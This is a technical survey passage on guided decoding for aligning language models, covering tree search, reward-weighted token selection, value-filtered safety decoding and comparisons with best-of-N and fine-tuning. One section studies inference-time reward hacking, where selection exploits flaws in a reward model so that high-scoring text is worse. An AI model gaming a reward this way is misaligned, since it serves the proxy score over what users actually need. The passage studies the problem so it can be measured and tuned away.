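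Huang and colleagues suggest writing the drafts with a model that needs less compute. *AdaDec* (2025), which uses greedy drafts for writing code, describes the same tradeoff: more candidates and longer drafts improve foresight but take more time. *DeepLook* (2026) saves work by looking ahead only when the base model's confidence drops. When it does, it samples several branches, extends each beyond the part it might keep, and scores the extension by the model's own average confidence, with no reward model.

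### Searching with the value model left over from PPO

PPO trains both a policy, which is the fine-tuned language model, and a value model, which predicts the reward still to come from an unfinished text. Developers usually keep the policy and discard the value model. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) uses both in a method called PPO-MCTS.

The value model left over from PPO suits guided decoding better than most scorers do. PPO trains it on unfinished text written by the policy it will guide, and its predictions include the KL penalties for later tokens. However, it predicts how the text will turn out if the policy finishes it without search.

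PPO-MCTS uses Monte Carlo tree search, the kind of search behind AlphaGo. Before choosing each token, the decoder builds a tree with the current prefix at its root, and each branch adds one token. It then runs S simulations, each with four stages:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the search moves down the branch with the highest Q(s, a) + c · p(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s + a)), and repeats this until it reaches a prefix it hasn't scored. Q(s, a) is the estimated return from adding token a to prefix s, p is the policy's probability, N counts visits and c is a constant.
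2. **Expansion.** The search attaches the policy's k most likely next tokens to that prefix as new branches.
3. **Evaluation.** The value model scores the prefix. The search drafts no ending.
4. **Backup.** The search goes back up to the root and updates each Q and N on the way. The value of a prefix becomes the average Q of its branches, weighted by their visits. Q itself is the value of the next prefix, after PPO's discount, minus the KL penalty for the token.

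In the carpet example, suppose the value model scores the root at −0.2, which is also the starting Q of every branch, and c = 8. Ignoring the KL penalty and the discount, the selection scores are 3.8 for "scrub", 2.2 for "blot" and 1.4 for "call". The search visits "scrub", which has a value of −1. In the second simulation, the scores are 1.8, 3.2 and 2.1, so the search visits "blot", which has a value of +1. In the third, they are 2.5, 3.1 and 2.6, so the search returns to "blot" and looks at the token after it. After S simulations, the decoder either samples a token according to the visit counts or takes the most visited one.

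The backup stage partly corrects for steering. In the example with tokens A and B, both tokens have value 1 under the policy. If the search visits the good ending after B three times and the bad one once, the backed-up value of B is (3 × 2 + 0) / 4 = 1.5, and B correctly looks better than A.

Standard tree search starts the Q of unvisited branches at zero. PPO's values can be in the tens, so the search would make nearly every later visit to the first branch with a high value. PPO-MCTS therefore starts each branch at its parent's value. Without this change, the share of texts with the desired positive sentiment fell from 86.7% to at most 79.7%.

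### How much the search improved the text

The table compares PPO-MCTS with ordinary sampling from the same policy.

| Task | Simulations per token | Policy alone | PPO-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations of negative prompts | 50 | 52.4% | 86.7% |
| Negative continuations of positive prompts | 50 | 65.3% | 91.1% |
| Highest toxicity in 25 samples (lower is better) | 20 | 0.188 | 0.124 |
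| Answer accuracy using generated background knowledge | 10 | 58.7% | 59.1% |
| Average reward of helpful and harmless replies | 20 | 1.72 | 1.75 |

The sentiment and toxicity tests used GPT-2 Large and texts of at most 20 tokens. The gains were much smaller for chat replies from LLaMA-7B. If the reward model matches people's preferences, the reward gain of 0.036 means that they would choose the searched reply 51% of the time. In a direct comparison, the searched replies' win rate among human raters was 5 points higher than the policy's. Liu and colleagues estimate that, with S simulations per token, the method is naively 2S times slower than sampling, or 40 times slower at 20 simulations, although the decoder can reuse part of each tree for the next token.

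Human raters also found a drawback to search in the sentiment test. For negative continuations, they more often chose the searched text as more negative (47% to the policy's 29%). But they more often chose the policy's text as more on topic (50% to 30%) and more fluent (44% to 34%).

Several ablations on positive sentiment help explain where the gain came from:

- **The scorer.** With the reward model in place of the value model, the success rate was 81.0% instead of 86.7%, and the text was less fluent.
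- **The tree.** Choosing among the top ten tokens by value, with no tree, succeeded 62.5% of the time. That baseline samples from the value scores without the policy's probabilities, so it is weaker than ordinary tokenwise guidance and says little about whether a tree beats it.
- **Best-of-50.** Picking the best of 50 samples with the reward model gave 72.2%. For a 20-token text, both methods run the policy on about 1,000 tokens, so the tree used that work better, though it also needed the value model.
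- **Number of simulations.** Success rose from 73.1% with 5 simulations to 79.0% with 10, 82.9% with 20 and 86.7% with 50, so the last 7.7 points took 40 more simulations, four times as many as the first 10. Increasing the simulations also made the text less fluent.
- **More training.** Ten times as much PPO training reached 86.3% with no extra cost at decoding time. The text was less fluent than the searched text, with a perplexity (how surprising another language model finds it) of 4.12 compared with 3.42.

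### TreeBoN: many openings instead of one

TreeBoN, from Qiu and colleagues, spends a best-of-N budget in rounds. With the usual settings and a 384-token limit, it works as follows:

1. The base model writes 128 openings of 96 tokens.
2. A scorer ranks them, and the decoder keeps the best 32.
3. The base model writes four continuations of each, again 96 tokens long, which gives 128 candidates.
4. The decoder repeats steps 2 and 3 until the responses are complete, then returns the one with the highest score.

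TreeBoN uses 128 candidates in every round, so it generates as many tokens as best-of-128, but it shifts tokens from weak openings to strong ones. Unlike ordinary blockwise decoding, it keeps 32 openings, so one mistaken score is less likely to ruin the answer.

TreeBoN doesn't draft endings for its partial responses. It scores them by comparing two language models, the base model p and a version of it after DPO training, π:

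score(first K tokens) = Σ_t (1/t) · log( π(y_t | x, y_<t) / p(y_t | x, y_<t) ).

Path consistency implies that if DPO had reached the response-level optimum, the sum of the log-ratios without the 1/t weights would equal λ times the soft value of the prefix, minus a constant that depends on the prompt. The DPO model would then supply the ideal prefix score, with no separate scorer to train.

The weights depart from this theory by favouring the start of a response. In a 96-token segment, the first ten tokens carry 57% of the total weight. Qiu and colleagues present the weighting as one of their main contributions, but at 384 tokens it won 62.1% of comparisons against best-of-128, while the unweighted sum won 61.5%. The standard errors are 2.8 points, so these results don't show a clear difference between the two.

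Qiu and colleagues tested two DPO models as scorers on four datasets, using 100 prompts and three random seeds. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred TreeBoN to best-of-128 with a reward model, averaged over the datasets.

| Maximum length (tokens) | First DPO scorer | Second DPO scorer (SFR) |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | 62.3% | 63.1% |
| 384 | 56.6% | 62.6% |
| 576 | 52.5% | 59.4% |
| 768 | 49.6% | 56.6% |

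The advantage shrinks as responses get longer, and with the first scorer it disappears. The 1/t weights may contribute, because candidates that share an opening differ only in their later tokens, which get very little weight in a long response.

At 192 tokens on AlpacaFarm, the gain came from replacing the judge, and the tree itself seems to add nothing. Best-of-128 with the first DPO model's unweighted score as the judge won 64.9% of comparisons against best-of-128 with the reward model, while TreeBoN won 63.6%. With the second DPO model, the figures were 61.6% and 63.7%. The tree did help at 384 tokens, where TreeBoN won 62.2% compared with 51.3% for best-of-128 using the first DPO model, and 62.5% compared with 56.0% using the second. The scorer matters just as much, since TreeBoN with an ordinary reward model barely beat best-of-128 at any length.

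The tree was also useful with a small budget. With N = 8, it generated 6% as many tokens as best-of-128 and won 54.5% of comparisons at 384 tokens, although that win rate is less than two standard errors above an even split.

Using TreeBoN this way requires a DPO model from the same family, which could write the answers itself. Qiu and colleagues compared TreeBoN with N = 64 against a beam search of width 128 that used the second DPO model directly. TreeBoN won 55.3% of comparisons at 192 tokens and 58.0% at 384.

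### Width, depth and cost

The three methods spend their computation differently:

| Method | Width | Depth | Work per token of the answer | Passes in sequence per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeAL | 5–10 candidate tokens | 32-token drafts | 160–320 drafted tokens | about 32 |
| PPO-MCTS | 10–50 tokens per branch point | a few tokens | 10–50 simulations, each with a policy pass and a value pass | up to 100 |
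| TreeBoN | 128 candidates, 32 kept | four segments | 128 tokens generated and scored | about 1 |

TreeBoN requires a lot of computation, but a GPU can run its candidates in parallel. Its weakness is that users see no output until the last round. PPO-MCTS can show each token as soon as the decoder picks it, but its simulations are hard to run in parallel because they depend on one another.

Zhang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward*, designed a tree search for text that people read as it is generated. They add a reward channel to the language model, so one pass gives both the next-token probabilities and an estimate of the final reward. A tree that branches four ways at three levels has 64 paths, but a GPU can extend all the branches at one level together. They estimate that decoding takes 3 times as long as greedy decoding, because each step needs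 three levels. The search still generates up to 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 segments for each one it keeps. An AI judge preferred the results to greedy decoding 79.7% of the time on three general datasets. Greedy decoding uses far less computation, so this comparison doesn't show that the tree search beats best-of-N.

Their search backs up the maximum value among the branches instead of the average. *W2S-AlignTree* (2025), a tree search in which a small model scores a larger one's text, does the same. The maximum is safer here than in FaRMA because the model has already written the best branch, so the decoder can follow it. The remaining danger is that the scorer overrates a branch, which becomes more likely as the tree grows.

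### When a trained scorer is enough

Lookahead would be pointless with an exact value function, because the function's score for a prefix already averages over every possible ending. Lookahead is worthwhile when the scorer is much more accurate on later text than on early text. In AdaSearch, the reward model's scores predicted the final reward much better after the third block than after the first, so drafting two more blocks before choosing the first would make the comparison between candidates far more reliable.

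Looking ahead should help most when the reward depends on something that can only be judged late in the response, such as a rhyme, a word limit or whether a program runs. A related sampling method from Markovic-Voronov and colleagues scored 9 to 15 points higher on coding problems than a version without lookahead, though the full method also rewrote weak partial answers. A short draft helps only if it reaches the text that determines the reward. A 32-token draft is long enough to check a ten-word limit, but after the first sentence of a 500-token essay it only gives the reward model a slightly longer unfinished text.

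Trained value models do better when the outcome is far away but predictable. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) compared the two approaches on two small base models, using a separate reward model to score replies to 100 harmful requests and 100 general instructions.

| Base model and prompts | No guidance | ARGS | Transfer Q* | Trained value model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
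| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | −6.47 | −3.51 | −4.52 | 12.99 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, instructions | 1.81 | −9.57 | −2.94 | 3.13 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, harmful requests | −21.17 | −17.34 | −18.38 | −6.37 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instructions | −17.96 | −18.05 | −18.72 | −12.43 |

The trained value model won all four comparisons. Transfer Q*, which drafts endings, helped a little on harmful requests and did worse than no guidance on general instructions. The value model in the table was trained with the final reward as the label for every prefix, like CD-FUDGE. A second version, trained only to make the average of its prefix scores match the final reward, did even better.

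These results probably make lookahead seem weaker than it is. The value models learned from an 8-billion-parameter reward model, while the baselines used reward models matched to the much smaller base models. Transfer Q* also relies on an aligned model to write its drafts, but neither base model was aligned.

A trained scorer also adds less decoding time if it runs only when the base model is uncertain about the next token. Hu and colleagues found that steering only the 20% to 80% of tokens where the base model's next-token entropy was high gave the best tradeoff between alignment and efficiency. Decoding with the *Length Value Model* (2026), which predicts how much text remains, took 4.55 times as long as unguided decoding when it scored every step and 1.90 times as long when it scored only the 19.5% of steps with high entropy.

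Tree search can also use a trained scorer, since every search above needs some way to score its branches. In *Alphazero-like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (2023), a learned value function scored partial solutions more reliably than a prompted GPT-3.5, although it was built on the much weaker LLaMA2-7B. With that value function, tree search beat sampling many complete solutions on four of the five tasks. On school maths problems, most of its advantage disappeared when the methods were compared at equal computation, and only a simple greedy search by value stayed ahead. Backing up values through the tree mattered most on problems that needed a deep search.

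## How strong can guidance be before the text suffers?

In the PPO-MCTS sentiment test, more simulations made the continuations more positive but less fluent. Tokenwise guidance has the same trade-off, controlled mainly by the weight on the reward. The KL-penalized objective takes this weight as an input and doesn't determine its value, so researchers try several values and inspect the text.

### Turning up the weight in ARGS

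Khanov and colleagues varied the reward weight w and the shortlist size k for their fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, using greedy selection on HH-RLHF prompts. They measured three things:

- **Average reward**, from the same reward model that guided the decoder.
- **Diversity**, the share of two-word sequences in a reply that are distinct, multiplied by the same shares for three- and four-word sequences.
- **Coherence**, the cosine similarity between embeddings of the prompt and the reply. SimCSE, a model that turns sentences into vectors, supplied the embeddings.

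As the guidance weight w increased, the average reward rose, peaked and then fell. Coherence was about the same at w = 0.5 and w = 1 as without guidance, but it dropped when w became too large. Diversity was generally higher with guidance. Results differed only slightly between k = 10 and k = 40. The main experiments used w = 1.5, which is higher than the two weights the paper describes as mild.

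The coherence score mostly measures whether a reply is on the same topic as the prompt. In one example from the paper, a user wants to put on a Christmas light show, and the unguided model's reply includes three questions about how many strings of lights the user wants to connect. That reply stays on topic, so it would probably score well. A false statement or a broken sentence could also score well if its words were related to the prompt. The diversity score is lower for repetitive text, but a string of random words would get a perfect diversity score.

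The fall in average reward is more informative because the guiding reward model was also the judge. If the decoder had only been exploiting that model's flaws, the score should have kept rising. It fell because ARGS maximizes the score of each unfinished prefix, and a series of high-scoring prefixes can end in a low-scoring reply. Khanov and colleagues suggest that a large w favours short-term rewards. For example, a friendly opening might score well as a complete reply, and another pleasantry might raise the score further. With a large enough w, the decoder could keep adding pleasantries and never address the carpet.

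### Why strong guidance breaks the text

Small increases in the per-token error rate matter more in long answers. Suppose the unguided model has a 0.1% chance at each step of picking a token that derails the sentence, and guidance raises this to 1%. Over 128 tokens, the chance of picking at least one rises from 12% to 72%. Over 512 tokens, it rises from 40% to 99%. The damage tends to spread because the base model predicts text that fits what came before, including the bad token. Blockwise decoding makes fewer choices, so its KL bound grows with the number of blocks instead of tokens.

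Xu and colleagues saw ARGS fail this way when a 7-billion-parameter reward model guided Tulu 2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval 2, which are general instructions that often call for long answers. ARGS produced gibberish at w = 1.5, and 0.4 was the largest weight at which it didn't. They also report that its replies often turned into gibberish as they got longer. Shen and colleagues later used the same two weights, 1.5 for HH-RLHF and 0.4 for the Tulu 2 models. Xu and colleagues suspect that the complete-response reward model scores unfinished text inaccurately, especially in long replies. But the base model, the reward model and the prompts all changed along with the length, so it's unclear from this experiment which change made the lower weight necessary.

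The same guidance weight w can be mild with one reward model and extreme with another. The Bradley-Terry loss does not constrain the scores of prefixes, so the gaps between candidate tokens can be large in one reward model and tiny in another. If the scores of ten candidates have a standard deviation of 0.2, then w = 1.5 multiplies the unnormalized probability of a token one standard deviation above average by e^0.3, or 1.35. If the standard deviation is 1, the factor is e^1.5, or 4.5. With the second reward model, w would have to be 0.3 to steer as gently as 1.5 does with the first.

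Strong guidance also produces unusual prefixes, unlike the text the scorer was trained on. Both the scorer and the base model's probabilities are less reliable on such prefixes, so early mistakes make later ones more likely. This is consistent with replies that start well and then deteriorate.

The shortlist limits which tokens guidance can choose, but it also protects fluency to some extent by excluding tokens with very low probability under the base model. At moderate weights, the exact size of the shortlist matters little. If the top token has a probability of 0.5 and another has 0.001, the second needs a reward advantage of 4.1 to win at w = 1.5. Candidates ranked eleventh to fortieth will rarely have an advantage that large, which would explain why k = 10 and k = 40 gave similar results. At w = 10, an advantage of 0.6 is enough, so the shortlist becomes the main remaining protection.

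A fixed shortlist protects the text least when the base model is nearly certain. After "the Eiffel", "Tower" may have a probability of 99.9%, so the other nine candidates in a shortlist of ten share the remaining 0.1%, and most of them are probably wrong. A large guidance weight w can still select one of them. Steering only the tokens where the base model is uncertain, as Hu and colleagues do, avoids this risk and saves computation.

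### Fluent text that games the reward

Over-optimized text is harder to spot than gibberish because it can read well and score highly with the guiding reward model, so detecting it takes an independent judge. In the ARGS sweep, the guiding reward itself fell, so over-optimization wasn't the main problem. The Mistral-7B-Instruct test described earlier looks more like over-optimization, because ARGS raised the guiding reward while a second reward model's score fell. However, GPT-4 still slightly preferred the guided replies, so even that evidence is mixed.

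*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) explains over-optimization through the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring of many responses is often one that the reward model overrates, and drawing more samples makes this more likely. The paper studies best-of-n and two variants of it, not tokenwise guidance.

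To see how quality can rise and then fall, let u again be the share of the base model's responses that a given response beats on reward-model score, and suppose that its true quality is u − 0.5·u⁵⁰. True quality then rises with the score for the bottom 94% of responses and falls for the rest. The top-scoring response has a quality of 0.5, about the same as an average one. The average quality of best-of-n is n/(n + 1) − 0.5·n/(n + 50).

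| n | Average share of responses beaten | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.49 |
| 5 | 83% | 0.79 |
| 11 | 92% | 0.83 |
| 50 | 98% | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.52 |

Quality peaks at n = 11, although the reward model's score keeps rising. Khalaf and colleagues call the peak the hacking threshold.

Their main theorem states that, for best-of-n and similar methods, true reward either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or has exactly one turning point. The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but it fails for some of them. Suppose true reward is 1 for responses whose scores are between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. Average true reward is then 0.61 for best-of-3, 0.05 for best-of-50 and 0.99 for best-of-5,000, so it has two turning points. The conclusion does hold when true quality rises and then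 falls with the score, as in the table.

### Finding the turning point

HedgeTune, the tuning algorithm in the same paper, uses a sample of base-model responses scored by both the guiding reward model and a more trusted judge, such as a larger reward model. It converts the guiding scores to percentiles. For each n, a formula gives the probability that best-of-n picks a response at any percentile, so one scored sample is enough to predict the true reward for every n. HedgeTune then solves for the n at which the predicted true reward stops changing. If there are several such points, it could return the wrong one, so plotting the predicted true reward against n would be sensible.

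It can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws one of n responses from a softmax over their scores instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. The best strength is where score and true reward have zero covariance among the responses the method picks, so a higher score no longer indicates better quality.

In the first of two tests, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post with the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and reversed the link between score and true reward for the top-scoring few percent. With the top 5% reversed, tuned soft best-of-n had about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onward. The experimenters built in this flaw themselves, so the result shows that the tuning works when the flaw is known.

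The second test was more realistic. It used the reward model AlpacaRM in place of human judgment and trained reward models of only 44 million parameters on AlpacaRM's preferences, in some runs with a quarter of the labels corrupted. A larger Pythia model generated 12,600 responses to each prompt. In some runs, the true reward rose and then collapsed as guidance grew stronger, and tuning the strength found the peak. In others, the small reward model conflicted with AlpacaRM throughout, and the best guidance strength was zero.

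HedgeTune's shortcut doesn't work for tokenwise guidance, because a guided decoder may write responses that don't appear in a sample from the base model. Each strength therefore needs newly generated text and new scores. The strength should still be chosen with a judge that didn't guide the decoding. ARGS also has more opportunities for the winner's curse, because it chooses among candidates at every token.

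### Blocking tokens instead of reweighting them

Ordinary guidance changes the probabilities at every step, even in answers that would have been fine without it. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) intervenes only when a token looks likely to lead to an unsafe response. Its value function V is the probability that the base model will finish the response safely. The decoder samples a token from the base model, keeps it if its estimated V is at least a threshold c, and otherwise draws another. If a whole batch of candidates fails, the decoder takes the one with the highest estimated V.

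Suppose someone asks how to clean a stained bathtub, and the candidates after "Use" are "soap", "bleach" and "ammonia". Answers that continue with "bleach" or "ammonia" sometimes go on to mix the two, which produces toxic gas.

| Token | Base probability | V | Filter at c = 0.5 | Reweighting at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "soap" | 60% | 0.98 | 67% | 80% |
| "bleach" | 30% | 0.55 | 33% | 17% |
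| "ammonia" | 10% | 0.30 | 0% | 3% |

The filter removes "ammonia" and leaves the other two tokens in their original 2-to-1 proportion. Of all distributions that give no probability to tokens below the threshold, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. The threshold is also easier to interpret than w because V is a probability, so a threshold of 0.5 means the same thing for every model with accurate estimates.

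With exact values, the filtered decoder is never less safe on average than the base model, and the chance of a safe ending never drops below c. Both results require at least one candidate to pass the filter at every step. This holds whenever the prompt's value is at least c, because a prefix's value V is the average of the values of its possible next tokens, so at least one of them must have a value as high as the prefix's.

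Another theorem limits unnecessary interventions, meaning cases where the filter would interrupt a response that was going to be safe. If the base model answers a prompt safely with probability p, the share of safe responses whose value ever drops below c is at most

( c / (1 − c) ) · ( (1 − p) / p ).

For p = 0.9, the limit is 2.8% at c = 0.2, 11% at c = 0.5 and 44% at c = 0.8. The proof tracks the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − V)/V, along responses that turn out safe. On average these odds don't rise from one token to the next, so they rarely climb far above their starting value. The limit is uninformative when c exceeds p because it is then above 100%.

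In practice the values are estimates, and the theorem may not hold for them. Einbinder and colleagues therefore collect safe base-model responses not used in training and choose c so that the filter would interrupt at most a chosen share, α, of similar responses. In their experiments the measured share stayed close to α. This calibration limits unnecessary interventions but doesn't guarantee any level of safety, because the scorer can still give a dangerous token too high a score.

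They also argue that reweighting amplifies errors in V because it exponentiates them, while only errors near the threshold affect the filter. Which method is more robust depends on the case. If errors in V never exceed 0.1, reweighting can shift at most 10% of the probability at λ = 2 and 46% at λ = 10, while the filter's output doesn't change if every true value is more than 0.1 from the threshold. But in the bathtub example, an estimate of 0.45 for "bleach" would make the filter block it, raising "soap" from 67% to 100%. The same error would raise "soap" only from 80% to 82% with reweighting.

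The experiments used chat models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families and a small network that estimated V from the base model's internal representations. ARGS, controlled decoding and CARDS all used the same estimates. At similar levels of harmlessness, the filter's responses stayed closest to the base model's, and their helpfulness was comparable or better. The other methods did most of their damage to responses that would have been safe anyway. However, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both labelled the training data and judged harmlessness, so the estimator was trained on labels from the same model that judged the results. The ARGS baseline also added the weighted value to the token's probability instead of its log-probability, so at w = 2 a value gap of 0.45 cancels a probability gap of 0.9, which is very strong guidance.

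Einbinder and colleagues then added random noise to the value estimates. The table shows the share of harmless responses with no noise and with the most noise, whose standard deviation was twice that of the values within a response.

| Dataset | Base model | Filter (no noise → most noise) | Controlled decoding (no noise → most noise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% → 94.5% | 90.5% → 89.0% |
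| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% → 87.5% | 79.5% → 79.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% → 89.5% | 88.5% → 87.0% |

The filter was safer than controlled decoding in 14 of the 15 comparisons across five noise levels, but it wasn't shown to be more robust to noise, since it lost 2.7 points on average and controlled decoding lost 1.0. The two methods were also run at very different strengths. The filter could interrupt 45% to 85% of safe responses, while controlled decoding used λ = 0.2, which can change the relative odds of two tokens by a factor of at most 1.22.

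### Setting a price on harm

The filter needs a yes-or-no definition of safety. Another approach keeps a graded reward for helpfulness and subtracts a penalty for harm:

score = reward − μ · harm.

Researchers usually set μ by hand. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, calculate it from a limit on average harm. Their method, LARA, treats μ as a price:

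1. The base model writes 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts, and two models score them for reward and harm.
2. For a trial value of μ, LARA gives each response a weight proportional to exp(score / β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty, and computes the weighted average harm.
3. Average harm can only fall or stay level as μ rises, so a binary search finds the price at which it meets the limit.

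To allow for error, LARA repeats the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data and uses the 97.5th percentile of the resulting prices. This takes about two minutes.

The calculation is exact for the response-level optimum, which best-of-N only approximates. With Llama-3.2-3B and best-of-20, the average harm score (lower is safer) was still below every limit that the base model could reach.

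| Limit on average harm | Price μ | Average harm achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | no solution | – |

Between the third and fourth rows, the price rises tenfold, but average harm falls by only 0.14. At a price of 17, the reward hardly affects the choice. A jump like this is a sign that the base model has few safer responses left and that stronger guidance will mostly reduce helpfulness.

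For token-level decoders, Chittepu and colleagues describe the price as a heuristic, because these decoders don't sample from the response-level optimum. They tested ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q with k = 50 and w = 2 on 1,024 prompts from BeaverTails. Scored by separate reward and harm models, all three were less harmful than unguided Llama but also less helpful. By the same scores, best-of-20 had the best balance of any method that left the weights unchanged. GPT-4o-mini rated CD-Q much higher, but GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the two separate models, so it may have been judging overall quality on both scales.

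Chittepu and colleagues attribute the differences between the token-level methods to how well each one scores prefixes, but the guidance strength could also explain the loss of helpfulness. LARA sets the balance between reward and harm, but not w, the total weight on the score. With w fixed at 2, raising the multiplier on harm from 0.6 to 2 raises the weight on harm from 1.2 to 4, so the decoder moves further from the base model. A w of 2 is also five times the largest weight that Xu and colleagues could use in ARGS without getting gibberish, although the two weights aren't directly comparable because the reward models differ. Only a sweep over w could show how much helpfulness weaker guidance would have kept.

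## Does guided decoding beat reranking complete responses or fine-tuning the model?

In Chittepu and colleagues' test, best-of-20 reranking balanced reward and harm better than ARGS, PARGS or CD-Q, although it needs no prefix scorer or guidance strength. Three papers from 2024, on controlled decoding, PARGS and GenARM, compared guidance with both reranking and fine-tuning on dialogue and summaries. Which method did best depended on the task, the judge and the strength of the reranking and fine-tuning baselines.

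### Controlled decoding on PaLM 2-XXS

Mudgal and colleagues generated replies with PaLM 2-XXS and fine-tuned their prefix scorers from the same model. For comparison, they trained the model with PPO, DPO and IPO, a variant of DPO with extra regularization. For DPO and IPO, the model being trained wrote two replies to each prompt, and the one with the higher reward was preferred. They ran each method at several strengths and plotted the results against KL divergence from the base model.

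In the first test, the reward was the log of the reply's length. Length can be counted exactly, so the test measures how efficiently each method steers without errors from a reward model. Blockwise decoding with CD-Q and K = 6 matched best-of-50, which is consistent with the KL bounds. Choosing among six candidates adds at most 0.96 nats per block, and best-of-50 adds at most 2.93 nats in total, so the bounds are about equal for a three-block reply. Both methods gave longer replies than PPO, DPO and IPO at the same KL divergence.

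Mudgal and colleagues also compared blockwise decoding on the base model with best-of-K on the DPO model, fixing the number of samples, K, at 4, 8 and 16. Blockwise decoding gave the better trade-off between length and KL divergence at all three values, and its lead grew with K.

Helpfulness and harmlessness were harder to improve. PaLM 2-L, a much larger Google model, compared each reply with one from the base model. Tokenwise control was only slightly better than the trained baselines with any of the scorers. Blockwise decoding beat PPO and IPO by a wide margin but did worse than best-of-K at the same KL divergence. On summaries of Reddit posts, blockwise decoding beat IPO, the only trained model in that comparison, and again did worse than best-of-K.

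Best-of-K has an advantage in this comparison because it uses the reward model, which was more accurate than CD-Q. But at a bound of 5 nats it needs about 400 complete replies, while blockwise decoding needed K = 32, or 32 replies' worth of text.

The runs on top of a DPO model show what guidance adds to fine-tuning. The DPO model needed only 8 candidate blocks to match the base model with 32. Combining DPO with blockwise decoding gave the best trade-off of all the methods in that plot, though its lead over blockwise decoding alone was narrow and appeared only at larger divergences. With K = 4 on the DPO model, blockwise decoding and best-of-4 gave about the same results, so the only clear benefit of using blocks at equal computation was that the reader saw text sooner.

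### PARGS on three tasks

Rashid and colleagues compared PARGS with best-of-10 and with fine-tuned models on three tasks. They scored 100 replies per method using a complete-response reward model that PARGS hadn't used for guidance.

| Method | Reddit summaries, GPT-2 Large | HH-RLHF dialogue, Llama-2-7B | UltraFeedback, Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance (top-k sampling) | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
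| Controlled decoding (CD-FUDGE) | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
| PPO | 2.41 | – | – |

PARGS had the highest average of the tokenwise methods on every task. On summaries, it was level with PPO and 0.16 ahead of best-of-10. A signed-rank test, which compares the methods prompt by prompt, favoured PARGS over best-of-10 (p = 0.008), but the lead is smaller than the standard error of either method's average.

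On the other two tasks, best-of-10 was far ahead, by 1.05 on dialogue and 0.94 on UltraFeedback. If the scoring model matched people's preferences, they would choose the best-of-10 reply 74% of the time on dialogue and 72% on UltraFeedback.

In GPT-4's comparisons of the same methods, the differences were in the same direction but smaller. The table shows the percentages of comparisons that PARGS won, tied and lost.

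| Opponent | Summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 55 / 0 / 45 | 36 / 11 / 53 | 29 / 19 / 52 |
| DPO | 59 / 1 / 40 | 27 / 14 / 59 | 65 / 7 / 28 |
| PPO | 56 / 0 / 44 | – | – |

The comparison with DPO depends on the task. On dialogue, PARGS and DPO had almost the same reward, but GPT-4 preferred DPO by more than two to one. On UltraFeedback, PARGS won easily, but the DPO model was a weak baseline because it scored 0.39 below the model without guidance. A better training run might have reversed that result.

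People also compared PARGS with three other methods on UltraFeedback, making 20 comparisons per method. They preferred PARGS to DPO 12 times, preferred DPO 3 times and called 5 ties. This small test didn't include best-of-10, which beat PARGS on that task, so it doesn't show which of those two methods people would prefer.

PARGS also had an adjustable guidance strength, λ, while best-of-N had a single setting. In a separate sweep on summaries with a shortlist of 10, the average reward was −0.02 at λ = 0.5, rose to 3.88 at λ = 1.5 and 2, and fell to 2.65 at λ = 2.5. Widening the shortlist to 15 at λ = 1.5 reduced it to 2.07. The main comparison also used λ = 1.5 and a shortlist of 10 but gave 2.36, so something else differed between the two experiments, perhaps the scoring model or the prompts. This 1.5-point gap is more than nine times the lead of PARGS over best-of-10.

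### GenARM against DPO and best-of-16

GenARM did better against fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues had the fine-tuned LLaMA-7B answer 300 HH-RLHF prompts in at most 128 tokens each, and used GPT-4 to compare the responses from four guided decoders with those from DPO.

| Method | Won against DPO | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 24% | 5% | 71% |
| Transfer Q* | 31% | 5% | 64% |
| CARDS | 38% | 8% | 54% |
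| GenARM | 48% | 7% | 45% |

With 300 prompts, the difference between GenARM's win and loss rates has a standard error of about 5.6 points, so a 3-point lead is too small to distinguish from a tie. The paper reports uncertainties of at most 0.6 points, probably because they measure how much the results changed when GPT-4 judged the same prompts again. GenARM's advantage over the other guided decoders is clearer: it won 65% of direct comparisons with ARGS and lost 26%, won 66% with Transfer Q* and lost 28%, and won 55% with CARDS and lost 40%.

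GenARM's reward model and the DPO model started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and trained on the same data for one epoch, so guidance did not reduce training in this test. GenARM also had to run two models for every token, while DPO ran one. For a developer with a single objective and a model of this size, DPO reaches the same quality with less compute.

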